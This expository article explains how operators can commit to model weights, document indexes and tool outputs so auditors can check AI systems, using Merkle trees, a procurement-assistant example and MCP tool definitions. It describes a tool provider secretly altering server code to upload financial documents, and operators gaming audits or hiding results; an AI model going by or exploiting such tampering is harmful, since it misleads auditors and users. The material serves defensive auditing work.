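# Binding retrieved documents and live tool outputs in audited AI systems

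## What a commitment fixes, and where retrieved text enters an AI system

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the text it is given when it answers. In many deployed systems, much of that text comes from outside sources. The system searches a store of documents, opens web pages or calls a service such as a price feed, then gives the model the results along with the user's question. Anyone who tests such a system in March is testing the model together with the documents and web pages as they were in March. By June, the documents and pages may have changed even if the weights have not.

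The operator runs the AI system and could change or misreport its inputs. The auditor tests the system or checks the operator's claims about it. Cryptography gives the auditor strong ways to catch an operator who swaps one piece of data for another. These methods work well for model weights, but less well for a web page that its owner may later rewrite.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest or hash. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies seven such functions, with digests of 160 to 512 bits. NIST calls them secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or to find two different messages that share one. Researchers have since found different messages that share a digest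 under SHA-1, the oldest of the seven. SHA-256, which has a 256-bit digest, is a common choice today. Changing one comma in a contract will, with very high probability, change its digest. Two people who each hold a copy of a 500-gigabyte file can therefore check that the copies match by comparing their 32-byte SHA-256 digests.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data, so that the publisher cannot later pass off different data as the original. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data and ρ is a freshly drawn random value. A simple commitment is the hash of ρ and m joined end to end. To open the commitment, the publisher reveals m and ρ, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published value.

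Such a scheme must be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the message. Hiding requires the random value, because if a firm published only the hash of a sealed bid, a rival could hash every plausible bid until one matched. Neither property guarantees that the message is true. An operator can commit to a forged invoice as easily as to a genuine one, and the commitment will show only that the invoice hasn't changed since.

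### A Merkle tree with four documents

If a collection is committed to with one hash over all its contents, checking a single item later requires the entire collection. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines the variant for public logs of website certificates. The log hashes each item to get a leaf hash, hashes neighbouring pairs together, and repeats this until one value remains. This value, the Merkle root, commits to the whole list.

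This example uses a toy hash to keep the arithmetic simple. Each of four documents contains a single number, the price a supplier quotes, and the prices are 12, 7, 30 and 25. The leaf hash of a document d is the remainder after dividing 5d + 3 by 101. The hash of a pair (a, b) is the remainder after dividing 2a + 3b + 1 by 101.

```
                 31               Merkle root
              /      \
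            39        85          hashes of pairs
           /  \      /  \
         63    38  52    27       leaf hashes
         12     7  30    25       documents
```

The left pair gives 2·63 + 3·38 + 1 = 241, which leaves 39. The right pair gives 186, which leaves 85. The top pair gives 334, which leaves 31, and the operator publishes 31.

Some weeks later the operator claims that the third document in the list was 30. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which contains the other hashes the checker needs to compute the root from that document. Here those are 27 and 39. The checker computes 52 from the document, combines 52 with 27 to get 85, combines 39 with 85 to get 31, and finds that this matches the published root. If the operator had claimed 31 instead of 30, the same steps would have ended at 61. The checker does not need to see the other three documents.

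The toy hash would be insecure in practice because document 131 has the same leaf hash as document 30 (5·131 + 3 = 658, which leaves 52), so an operator could swap one for the other and the proof would still pass. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a pair. Laurie and colleagues also prefix leaves and pairs with different bytes before hashing, so that nobody can present two joined hashes as a document. A proof is short because it needs only one hash for each level of the tree. That means two hashes for four documents, and twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, for a little over a million.

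### What committing to audited weights achieves

An auditor tests a model, and the operator publishes a commitment to its weights. Anyone with access to the deployed weights can then check that they are the tested ones by recomputing a hash. If the weights are secret, a proof has to replace this check. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurance company passes an audit and then sends each customer a zero-knowledge proof with the decision on their claim. Such a proof shows that the company did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its private inputs. Here, it shows that the decision came from running a private model on the customer's data and that this model matches the published commitment, so the company can no longer have one model audited and deploy another. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme that relies on random checks. The provider publishes a hash commitment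 to its reference model at deployment, logs about 1 KB per token of output, and must account for any response selected for audit.

All of this establishes which model ran, but not whether the audit measured that model properly. Luck and colleagues show that a provider who saw the audit data before committing could certify a model at over 99% accuracy even though it scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

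The inputs need checking as well. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a financial firm that must prove that its credit scores come from the approved model. The firm runs the model on an approved set of input data, and the auditor checks the origin of that data separately, as another item on a regulatory checklist. Checking the data separately is reasonable when someone has approved it beforehand, but a system that searches and browses takes in unapproved text while it is answering.

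### One question through a procurement assistant

In a hypothetical but typical case, buyers at a large company ask an AI procurement assistant 10,000 questions a day about suppliers, contracts and prices. The assistant can search an internal index of 1,048,576 (2^20) passages from contracts, policies and supplier correspondence. It can also search the open web and query a currency-rate service. On Monday a buyer asks what 400 safety helmets would cost in euros under the current contract, and whether anyone sells them for less.

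The contract price comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a design introduced by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Before any question arrives, the operator splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Lewis and colleagues prepared a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia this way, splitting it into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. The passages, their embeddings and the search structure over them make up the retrieval index.

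When the buyer's question comes in, the system derives a search query from it, computes the query's embedding, and looks for the passages whose embeddings score highest against it. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product as the score, which is calculated by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. Scoring every passage in a large index takes too long, so they used an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the index and can miss the closest passage. The k highest-ranked passages are the top-k result. The system pastes them into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from the whole prompt.

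Suppose the assistant retrieves the top eight of 1,048,576 passages, including a contract clause that sets the price at $18.50 per helmet. The model receives only those eight, so its answer can depend on whether a single passage makes the list. If the operator has committed to the index, an inclusion proof will show that the clause belongs to it, but not that the search ranked the clause correctly or that no newer contract should have ranked above it. For that, the operator needs a proof about the search itself, of the kind that Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built in *V3DB*.

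The rest of the question needs the web and an exchange rate, so here the assistant works as an agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a core, which is the language model, together with a set of authorised tools. The core reads the transcript, the ordered record of everything the model has read, written and requested during the run. It then produces some text and, if it needs more information, one or more tool calls. The system carries out the calls and appends the results to the transcript, and the core reads the longer transcript and continues. The prompt for a search loop in *RAG or Learning?* (2026) requires the model to either propose a new query or give its final answer at each turn.

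For the helmets, the model first requests a web search and gets back a rival supplier's page with a price of $17.90. It then requests the exchange rate and gets back 0.90 euros to the dollar. With both results in the transcript, it answers that 400 helmets cost €6,660 under the contract and €6,444 from the rival.

On Thursday a second buyer asks the same question. The rival's page now lists $19.20, and the dollar is worth 0.91 euros. The contract price comes to €6,734 and the rival's to €6,988.80, so the assistant gives the opposite advice, even though its weights haven't changed since Monday.

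### Fixing the model leaves the documents and tools free

The output of such a system can be written as

y = M(x, R(q, D_t), T_t(c), r)

M is the model and x is the user's request. R is the search, which runs a query q over D_t, the documents at time t. T_t is the tools as they behave at time t, c is the call the system makes to them, and r is the randomness the model uses to pick its words. For an agent, the formula condenses a whole loop in which the model writes q and c after reading earlier results, so a different result at one step can change the query or call at the next.

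If a commitment fixes M, then M, the request x and the web search call c are the same on Monday and Thursday, and r could be too. But T_t(c) contains a price of $17.90 on Monday and $19.20 on Thursday, so M receives different inputs and can return different outputs. Both runs pass every check against the commitment, because the operator computed it only from the weights. The commitment doesn't fix D_t either. If a colleague files a new helmet contract on Tuesday, R(q, D_t) may change, but the commitment to M will not. The commitment also would not expose an operator who removed the rival's page from Monday's search results and let the assistant report the contract as the cheapest offer.

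An operator can commit to more than the weights. Grigor and colleagues hash a document that lists an agent's model, its tools, each tool's web address and the method for checking each tool's output. In their trading agent example, the list includes a public price feed. The hash fixes which feed the agent is supposed to query, but not the price the feed returns.

Lewis and colleagues saw the freedom of D_t as an advantage, since an operator can update the system's knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining. They tested this with questions about world leaders at two dates. Using the same weights throughout, the system answered 70% and 68% of the questions correctly when the index matched the date of the question, and 12% and 4% when the indexes were swapped.

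The answers to those questions had changed. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, used 400 ordinary factual questions. They held the model, the prompt and the search settings constant and expanded only the collection of web text being searched, from one of its seven parts to all seven. They asked the model each question twice at each size. With the collection unchanged, the two answers differed in meaning 10.9% of the time, which is the effect of r. Between the small and the large collection, answers differed 21.1% of the time. On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different one both times with the large. For example, its answer to a question about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer changed from the Devastator to the Executor. Accuracy, measured by exact matches with the reference answers, fell by only 1.5 percentage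 points, so that score alone would have revealed very little of the change.

Most answers did survive, agreeing in meaning 79% of the time even though the two lists of eight passages had an average of 1.19 documents in common. On a second set of 200 trivia questions, only five flipped in the same stable way. Ning and Li also enlarged an index rather than letting one age, and used models from a single family, so their figures do not give a rate for the procurement assistant. They do show that one cannot assume a system with the same weights and prompt will keep giving the answers the auditor saw.

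The operator can solve at least part of the problem for the internal index by hashing its existing documents now and publishing the root. This does not work for the rival's price next Thursday, because that price does not exist yet.

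## Sorting the inputs by who controls them and when they are fixed

The contract clause, the rival's page and the exchange rate all reach the procurement assistant as text in its prompt, but they differ greatly in ways that matter for an audit. The operator can save the contract clause months ahead, the rival can rewrite its page at any time, and Thursday's exchange rate is not set until Thursday. An engineer preparing a system for audit therefore starts by listing everything outside the weights that can enter the prompt. For each input, the engineer asks who controls it, when its content becomes final, and whether the operator can keep a copy.

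An auditor must guard against whoever controls an input. For the internal index, that is the operator. For a web page, the site's owner may change the text, and the operator may also misreport what the owner sent. Nobody can commit to an input before a question arrives unless its content is already final. Someone must also keep a copy, because opening a commitment means producing the data. If a licence lets the assistant query a database but forbids storing the results, the operator has only a hash that nobody can check.

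The table applies these questions to the assistant, plus a licensed database of supplier credit ratings and a tool that places purchase orders.

| Input | Who controls the content | When it becomes final | Can the operator keep a copy? | What the operator can fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal index | The operator, although suppliers write some of the documents | At the last update of the index | Yes, all of it | The full content |
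| Licensed database | The vendor | At each release, or at each query if the vendor hosts it | If the licence allows it | A delivered release, or else the vendor and the query format |
| Search engine's ranking | The search company | When the engine answers | Only the results it returned | The engine, the query settings and the number of results to open |
| Rival's web page | The rival | When the rival's server answers | Usually, the page as it arrived | A list of allowed sites |
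| Currency-rate service | The provider | When the service answers | Usually, the response | The service's address and the request format |
| Purchase-order tool | The supplier, whose stock and systems determine the result | When the order goes through | The request and the receipt | The tool's definition and a spending limit |

The operator can treat the licensed database much like the internal index if the vendor delivers it as a monthly file, but the database behaves like the currency service if the assistant queries it on the vendor's server. The inventory should therefore record how the data arrives as well as what it is.

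The purchase-order tool poses a further difficulty because using it changes the supplier's stock. If the supplier has 1,000 helmets and the assistant orders 400, an identical second call would order another 400 from the remaining 600. An auditor therefore cannot repeat such a call just to check its output.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server lists the tools it offers and a client, the software around the model, calls them. A server can attach hints to each tool that indicate whether it only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without hints counts as the riskier case on all four.

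The hints give the engineer a quick first sort, but a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Clients must therefore treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. "External" can also mean outside the company network or outside a single machine, depending on where the server runs. None of the hints covers when the content becomes final or whether the operator may store it, so the engineer still has to check each tool.

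### Why nobody can commit to a response that does not exist yet

Suppose the operator wants to commit on Monday to the price that the rival's page will show on Thursday. The operator picks a price m and a random value ρ, and publishes C = Commit(m; ρ). On Thursday the page shows a price v. To open C to v, the operator needs a random value ρ′ such that Commit(v; ρ′) = C.

If m equals v, the operator guessed correctly. With 500 equally likely prices, the chance of that is 1 in 500. For a whole web page, with stock counts, a timestamp and sentences not yet written, the chance is negligible. If m differs from v, the operator has two openings of the same commitment, (m, ρ) and (v, ρ′), which the binding property rules out.

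An operator might instead publish C before choosing m and hope to construct a suitable message later. This fails too, because a method that worked for any price would break binding. If we copied the operator's computer just after it published C, then gave one copy a Thursday price of $19.20 and the other a price of $18.75, the two copies would produce openings of C to different prices.

*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) examined how hard this would be in practice. In its example, someone calling himself Nostradamus places a newspaper advertisement in early 2006 containing a hash computed with the older function MD5. He claims that the hashed message predicts the closing price of every S&P 500 stock on the year's last business day. After that day, he publishes a message that matches the hash, beginning with the correct prices and continuing with vague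 prophecies. With an ideal hash of n bits, he would have needed either a lucky guess or about 2^n attempts.

Real hash functions can allow an attack that takes less work. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process a message block by block and carry an intermediate value from each block to the next. Before publishing anything, the attacker searches for collisions and builds a tree in which 2^k different intermediate values all lead to the same final hash. Once the prices are known, the attacker writes them down and tries about 2^(n−k) filler blocks until one produces an intermediate value in the tree. The tree supplies the remaining blocks, and the vague prophecies in the message disguise the filler. Kelsey and Kohno put the work at 2^87 steps for MD5, 2^108 for SHA-1 and 2^172 for SHA-256, the last of which is far out of reach. Even so, an auditor does well to specify the exact format of a committed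 message, leaving no room for filler.

An operator can also fake a prediction without breaking any cryptography. The operator puts all 500 plausible prices into a Merkle tree on Monday and publishes the root, then on Thursday presents a valid inclusion proof for $19.20. The proof shows only that $19.20 was on a list of every plausible answer. An operator can do the same thing by publishing 500 separate commitments and opening only the one that turned out to be correct. An auditor who receives proof of a seemingly correct prediction should ask for the whole list.

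Hashing works on live data, then, but only after the data has arrived.

### Content, rules and observations

An operator can still make some kind of commitment for every row of the table. Besides committing to the content itself, the operator can commit in advance to a rule for obtaining it, or commit to an observation once it has come in.

Committing to content in advance works well for the internal index and any database that arrives as a file. If the operator publishes a root over the contract passages before the March audit, an inclusion proof in June can show that a passage given to a buyer was in the collection the auditor tested. The auditor can read that collection, check it for errors and test the assistant on it, and the findings about the text remain valid as long as the root is unchanged.

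A rule names a source or a procedure. It might list the sites the assistant may open, or specify a search engine, the form of the query and the number of results to read. For the exchange rate, it might require the assistant to call one address and use one field of the response. Grigor and colleagues make such rules quite strict by including hashes of two pieces of code in the price feed entry of their trading agent's identity document. One piece turns the model's request into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the response. Without these hashes, an operator could query the declared service for the wrong currency, or discard half the reply, and still claim to have used the declared source.

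An auditor can learn from a committed rule what the system was supposed to do, and can then recognise a breach given evidence of what it actually did. This is more useful when the rule leaves little open, such as a single number from a named currency service, than when it permits any search of the open web, which leaves nearly everything open. A rule also doesn't protect against a bad source. Grigor and colleagues assume that each named service works as specified, so if the currency service returns a wrong rate, the agent's output will still pass verification.

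An observation is a response that has already arrived. The operator hashes it together with the request and the time, and publishes the hash. The auditor can then check that the record has not changed since publication. For example, an operator who publishes every evening cannot rewrite Monday's prices without detection when a buyer complains on Friday. But the hash does not show that the response was genuine, so an auditor may also want a witness to the web session.

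The hash also does not show that the record is complete. An operator who fetched the rate five times in an hour could publish only the most convenient value. Grigor and colleagues assume that the operator can disclose results selectively in this way, and their guarantees apply only to results that the operator eventually delivers.

Thursday's answer uses all of these. The clause with the price of $18.50 is committed content. A rule names the currency service and permits the rival's site. The observations are an exchange rate of 0.91 and a rival price of $19.20. From these inputs, the auditor can recompute both of Thursday's totals. In March the auditor could have checked the clause and the rule, but not the two observations that reversed the advice.

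### A tool's description, code and output

A tool needs more than one line in the inventory because its description, code and output can each change while the others stay the same. The description gives the model the tool's purpose and instructions for calling it. The code runs when the model calls the tool, and the output depends on that code and any data it reads.

The model reads a tool's description, so the description is an input like any other, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like configuration. If a currency tool's description changes from "returns the current exchange rate" to "always call this tool before recommending a supplier", the assistant may behave differently even though the tool returns the same numbers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification dated 28 July 2026, lists a name, a description and an input schema as parts of a definition,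 with an optional title, icons, output schema and hints, but no version, hash or signature. An output schema can require the rate to be a number, but it does not fix its value.

A client can learn about changed tool definitions in two ways. When it fetches the list of tools, the server's response includes how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh (300,000, or five minutes, in the specification's example). Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal that introduced this field, calls it "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", since the server may change the list sooner. A server can also send a notice when its list changes, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), it must send it only to clients that have requested that type of notice. The notice reports only that something changed, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare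 it with the old one.

The list may also depend on the caller's credentials, so an auditor who connects with a test account may get a different list from the deployed assistant's. The auditor should ask for the list that the assistant received.

Definitions change often enough for this to matter. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools that MCP servers first offered with those in the latest versions and found that 32.5% had changed and 22.1% were gone. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An auditor cannot look up old definitions in the public registry of MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Unless the operator saved the March definitions, they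 may be lost.

Several proposals would attach signatures or hashes to tool definitions. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed in *ETDI* that a tool's provider sign each definition and issue a new signed version for every change. The client stores a hash of the definition the user approved and asks for approval again if the content changes, even under the same version number. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes how a registry could hold the providers' public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes for auditors.

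A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would change the protocol itself to have servers publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had already built something similar. The changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for the July version include neither digests nor signatures for tool definitions.

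Without waiting for a standard, an operator can have the client hash the definitions whenever it fetches them, compare the result with the hash from the audit, and stop using any tool whose definition has changed. The operator should do this for every tool. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that rechecking tools according to how much they had changed in the past misses too many changes in other tools. It recommends tying approval to the content and regularly checking the whole list.

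None of this covers the code that the tool runs. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider alters the program on the server so that it also uploads financial documents, while the tool still appears as version 1.0. Their scheme can include a hash of the tool's formal interface, which would expose a change to the interface. But if the provider changes only the program and leaves the definition and interface as they were, the old signature remains valid. Assay's *Tool Definition Digest Binding* (2026), a design note for a smaller project, acknowledges this limit. Its digest records which definition somebody reviewed but does not cover the implementation. An operator that runs the tool on its own machines can hash the program as well, but it usually has no access to the program if the tool runs on someone else's server.

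A tool's output can change even when everything else appears constant. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. In all ten rounds from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave outputs that differed from the originals, although the arguments and every recorded server version were identical. An unchanged version number does not prove that the code was unchanged, and the study did not investigate whether any change was malicious. In another case, excluded from the count, a tool that lists accessible directories gave a new answer because the researchers' own machine had changed. An operator could cause the same kind of change with a routine software update.

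### What a ban on live inputs would cost

For some tasks, the operator can sensibly avoid these problems by banning live inputs. For example, an assistant that answers questions about a company's travel policy needs little besides the policy, and the operator can commit to the policy in full.

A ban would make the procurement assistant much less useful. It could still report the contract price of $18.50, but it could not check whether anyone sells the helmets for less today or place an order. Saved copies would not solve the problem. If the assistant used Monday's page and exchange rate on Thursday, it would still recommend the rival, and a buyer who followed that advice would overpay by €254.80 even though every commitment would pass verification. Lewis and colleagues saw the same effect when they paired questions about world leaders with an index from the wrong date. A ban would also defeat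 the purpose of the trading agent built by Grigor and colleagues, which uses a price feed to make regular portfolio decisions.

A ban also has to cover more than web access, because outsiders can change other inputs after the audit. Supplier emails enter the internal index, and a client may fetch new tool descriptions each time it starts.

The operator can limit how often live data enters without banning it. It could fetch the exchange rate once each morning, publish its hash, and use that rate for all 10,000 of the day's questions, so the auditor has one response to check instead of thousands. The rate is an observation when it arrives at eight o'clock, but it is committed content by the time a buyer asks a question at ten.

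Saved data can go out of date. If the dollar moves from 0.90 to 0.91 euros during the day, the estimate for the $7,400 order is €74 too low. A buyer comparing suppliers may accept that error, but an accountant settling the invoice probably won't. Searching saved web pages involves the same trade-off, and their prices and stock levels may be even older. An operator can choose between saved and live data for each task, and use the logs of past tool calls to count how many questions needed a live answer.

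## Freezing and committing a document index

The internal index is the easiest of the procurement assistant's inputs to freeze, because the operator holds all of it and decides when it changes. A snapshot is a saved, versioned copy of the retrieval index at one moment. To commit to a snapshot, the operator has to hash more than the documents, because the passages that reach the model also depend on how the operator split, embedded and indexed the text.

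### From documents to a published root

The operator first converts every document's text to one canonical form, so that the same text always gives the same bytes. Two files can look identical on screen and still have different hashes. For example, Unicode can represent the letter é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. A written rule for encoding, accents and line endings removes such differences. Extracting text from a PDF can also introduce errors, such as merging two columns of a price list, so the operator keeps and hashes the original file too. An auditor can then tell an error in the original document from an error in the extraction. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly tracks preprocessing failures separately from failures in retrieval and generation.

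Next, the operator splits each document into passages by a fixed rule that sets their length and overlap. A contract might state a price of $18.50 per helmet in one sentence and restrict it to orders under 300 in the next. If the split falls between the two sentences, the search may return the price without the restriction. A buyer of 400 helmets would then get a wrong answer even though nobody altered the document.

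The operator then computes an embedding for each passage and records the embedding model's version, a hash of its weights and the numerical precision. If a vendor hosts the model, the operator cannot hash the weights, but it can still save and hash the embeddings.

The operator then builds the search structure. Qiu and colleagues use a common type called IVF-PQ, which groups the embeddings into lists, each around a central point called a centroid. It stores each embedding as a short code, whose parts refer to entries in small tables called codebooks. For each query, the search opens only the lists with the nearest centroids and scores the passages in them. The operator saves the finished structure and its settings, including how many lists each query opens.

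In Qiu and colleagues' scheme, each leaf hash covers a passage's place in its list, a flag for whether that place is in use, the content to return, and the passage's code. A Merkle tree over each list gives a list root. The operator hashes each list root together with the list's centroid, builds another tree over the results, and hashes the codebooks separately. These hashes cover the search structure but not the original files or the full embeddings, so the operator hashes those as well and builds an ordinary Merkle tree over the passages.

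Finally, the operator signs and publishes a manifest that lists all the parts. For Monday's snapshot it might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
snapshot            no. 214, Monday 00:00 UTC
original files      61,300 files             root  c41e...
passages            1,048,576 passages       root  9f07...
splitting rule      100 words, no overlap    hash  2b8d...
embedding model     weights, 32-bit          hash  e650...
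embeddings          384 numbers each         hash  77a2...
search structure    lists and codebooks      root  0d9b...
search settings     open 64 of 8,192 lists, top 8, ties by identifier
next snapshot due   Tuesday 00:00 UTC
```

### Why a root over the documents is not enough

An operator who commits only to the documents could swap the embedding model after the audit and replace about half of the retrieved documents without changing the document root. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran 100 queries over the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. They compared each query with every document, so the differences did not come from approximate search. Any two models had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents in common, and they ranked the shared documents quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.38, where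 1 would mean the same order.

The search structure also affects the results when the embeddings stay the same. Qiu and colleagues built two versions of their search structure over a standard test set of a million vectors, one with 8,192 lists and one with 1,024 larger lists. Each version searched 1 in 128 of its lists per query. The true nearest neighbour was in the top ten for 74.6% of queries with 8,192 lists and 67.5% with 1,024, so at least 7% of the queries must have returned different top tens.

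### Hashing and rebuilding a million passages

The assistant's 1,048,576 passages give a tree with 20 levels above the leaves, so an inclusion proof is 640 bytes long. Building the tree takes about 2.1 million hashes (1,048,576 for the leaves and 1,048,575 for the pairs), which an ordinary computer can compute in seconds.

If one passage changes but keeps its position, the operator recomputes its leaf hash and the 20 hashes above it, and the other 2,097,130 hashes stay the same. But a small edit may change many passages. If passages are 100 words long, adding ten words at the start of a 3,950-word contract shifts every later boundary and changes all 40 passages, so the operator recomputes at most 840 hashes. Adding a passage beyond the 1,048,576th adds a level to the tree, and most proofs grow to 672 bytes.

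Hashing gives the operator little reason to avoid hourly snapshots. If 2,400 passages change every day, updating the tree takes at most 50,400 hashes a day, whether the operator does it once at midnight or in 24 hourly batches. Publishing 24 roots a day takes 768 bytes instead of 32.

Rebuilding the search structure takes far longer. Qiu and colleagues rebuild theirs after every update before they publish a new commitment. On a server with 256 processor cores, a build over a million vectors took between 39 seconds and 76 minutes, depending on the length of the vectors and the number of lists. An operator who takes hourly snapshots would spend under 16 minutes a day on the fastest builds, but could not finish the slowest before the next snapshot was due. Most of the 76 minutes was spent evening out the lists so that a later proof has a fixed size. An ordinary structure with the same settings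 took under six minutes to build.

Storage could also become a problem. The embeddings in the example manifest take 1.6 GB at four bytes per number, so full hourly copies would fill 14 TB a year, compared with about 590 GB for daily copies. The operator can avoid most of this duplication by storing each version of a passage and its embedding only once. The codes that Qiu and colleagues tested take eight bytes per passage, so a complete search structure needs only tens of megabytes, and the operator can keep every version of it.

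More frequent snapshots give buyers fresher answers. If a colleague files a new contract at 9:05, buyers can find it at 10:00 with hourly snapshots but must wait until midnight with daily ones. The operator can combine the two schedules by rebuilding the main index each night and searching a small supplement of new passages alongside it during the day. If the supplement holds 2,400 passages or fewer, the system can score every one without a search structure. The supplement also needs its own hourly root and a list of the passages in the main index that are no longer current.

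### Whether the same search gives the same passages

An auditor can check a snapshot by rebuilding it from the documents and comparing hashes, but only if the same steps always produce the same bytes. Building an IVF structure usually starts from random centroids, and building an HNSW index, another common type, involves random choices when linking embeddings into a graph. When several processor threads share the work, they may also add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

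Wang and colleagues measured the size of these effects with a test framework called ReproRAG. They fixed the random seeds and the number of threads, then built and searched each index five times using the same saved embeddings. Six configurations from FAISS, a widely used search library, returned the same documents in the same order every time. Searches on graphics processors and searches split across four machines did too. The embedding models also gave identical numbers in every run, even with settings that allow non-deterministic operations. Approximate search can miss the closest passage, but under these conditions any misses were the same in every run.

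In the four-machine tests, every machine finished building before any search began, and a single machine merged the results, so a live service that updates its index while answering questions may behave differently. Wang and colleagues also compared lists of results, so their findings do not guarantee that two builds would produce files with the same hash. Changing the numerical precision always changed the embeddings slightly, with a distance of about 0.0006 between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. A difference that small can affect the ranking only when two passages have almost equal scores, but it completely changes the hash.

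Retrieval needs a rule for breaking exact ties. Suppliers reuse standard clauses word for word, and identical passages have identical embeddings. Compression creates more ties because different embeddings can share a code. If two passages tie for eighth place, only one reaches the model. The ranking conditions in the scheme from Qiu and colleagues require only that no omitted passage be closer to the query than a listed one, so an operator could choose whichever tied passage is more convenient. The manifest above prevents this by ordering tied passages by identifier.

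A busy service may also run several copies of the index, called replicas, on different servers. If the operator updates them one at a time, a buyer who asks the same question twice just after midnight may get one answer from Monday's snapshot and another from Tuesday's. The operator can attach the snapshot number to every result and keep using the old snapshot until all replicas have the new one.

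It is safest for the operator to keep and hash the search structure it built, so that nobody has to reproduce it. Later searches load the same file, so randomness during building doesn't matter. The auditor can check the embeddings separately by recomputing a random sample and allowing for small rounding differences. If the operator had tampered with 1% of the embeddings, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered embedding.

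### Running an old query again

In June, an auditor may want to know which passages the assistant retrieved for a buyer in March. Searching the June index will not answer this, even if everything works properly. Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. On average, about 80% of each query's original top 50 documents remained, in the same relative order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged index, so this is roughly the expected turnover if they were as relevant as the old ones.

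Scientists have the same problem when they cite a database that keeps changing. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, published recommendations for such citations in 2015, and Rauber and Parsons (2025) revised them in the draft *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*. Under these recommendations, the database keeps every version of a record and stores the time each change became visible. It also stores each query that someone may need again, with the time it ran and a hash of the result. To recover an old result, it reruns the query on the data as they stood then and compares the hashes. The records need a fixed sort order, because the same eight passages in a different order would produce a different hash.

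Suppose a new contract lowers the helmet price from $18.50 to $17.60 at 9:05 next Tuesday. The operator keeps the old clause, marking it as visible until 9:05 and the new clause as visible from then on. A stored query from Monday will then return $18.50, and one from Wednesday will return $17.60. If the exact time of a query could reveal something private, Rauber and Parsons allow the operator to store the time of the last update instead.

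They recommend limiting stored queries to functions that any system can recompute exactly, and they warn against similarity scores, which depend on the software and its numerical accuracy. This advice is hard to follow with vector search, but the operator can work around the problem by splitting the search into two steps. The stored query selects every passage visible at a given time, which a database can repeat exactly. The similarity search then runs on those passages with the saved search structure and software. The operator also saves the identifiers of the eight retrieved passages and publishes a hash of the list. If a new processor ranks the passages differently years later, the auditor can still see which eight the operator recorded at the time.

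Rauber and Parsons reject saved copies as a substitute for versioned records, because copies waste storage and delay the use of new data until the next export. They allow copies as an extra precaution. The operator of a search index practically needs such copies, because selecting the old passages does not recreate the lists and codes built from them. When the operator moves to a new database, it must convert the stored queries and check that they still return the same results.

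### Old roots and conflicting roots

A commitment binds the operator to a snapshot, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it does not show that the snapshot is authorised. If the operator publishes an outdated or manipulated index and answers from it faithfully, every proof will pass. Their scheme leaves it to others to establish which snapshot is authorised, for instance through manifests signed by the data owner and recorded in a public log.

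An operator who wanted to favour an existing supplier could keep using a snapshot from before a rival's cheaper contract arrived. The last line of the manifest guards against this. If Tuesday's snapshot is due at midnight and no new root has appeared by one o'clock, the buyer's software can warn the buyer or reject the answer. The operator could also publish a new root on time but leave the contract out of the index. The colleague who filed the contract can catch this by asking for an inclusion proof the next morning.

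The operator could also show one root to the auditor and another to buyers. Both would receive valid proofs and notice nothing wrong. A public log of roots makes this harder. The certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues specify support a consistency proof, which shows that a longer log still begins with all the entries of a shorter one. For example, the toy tree with root 31 could be a log that first held only 12 and 7, with root 39, and later grew to 12, 7, 30 and 25. The operator supplies the hash 85, and anyone who saved the old root can combine 39 with 85 to get 31. If the operator had replaced the 7 with a 9, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to 39 and the check would fail.

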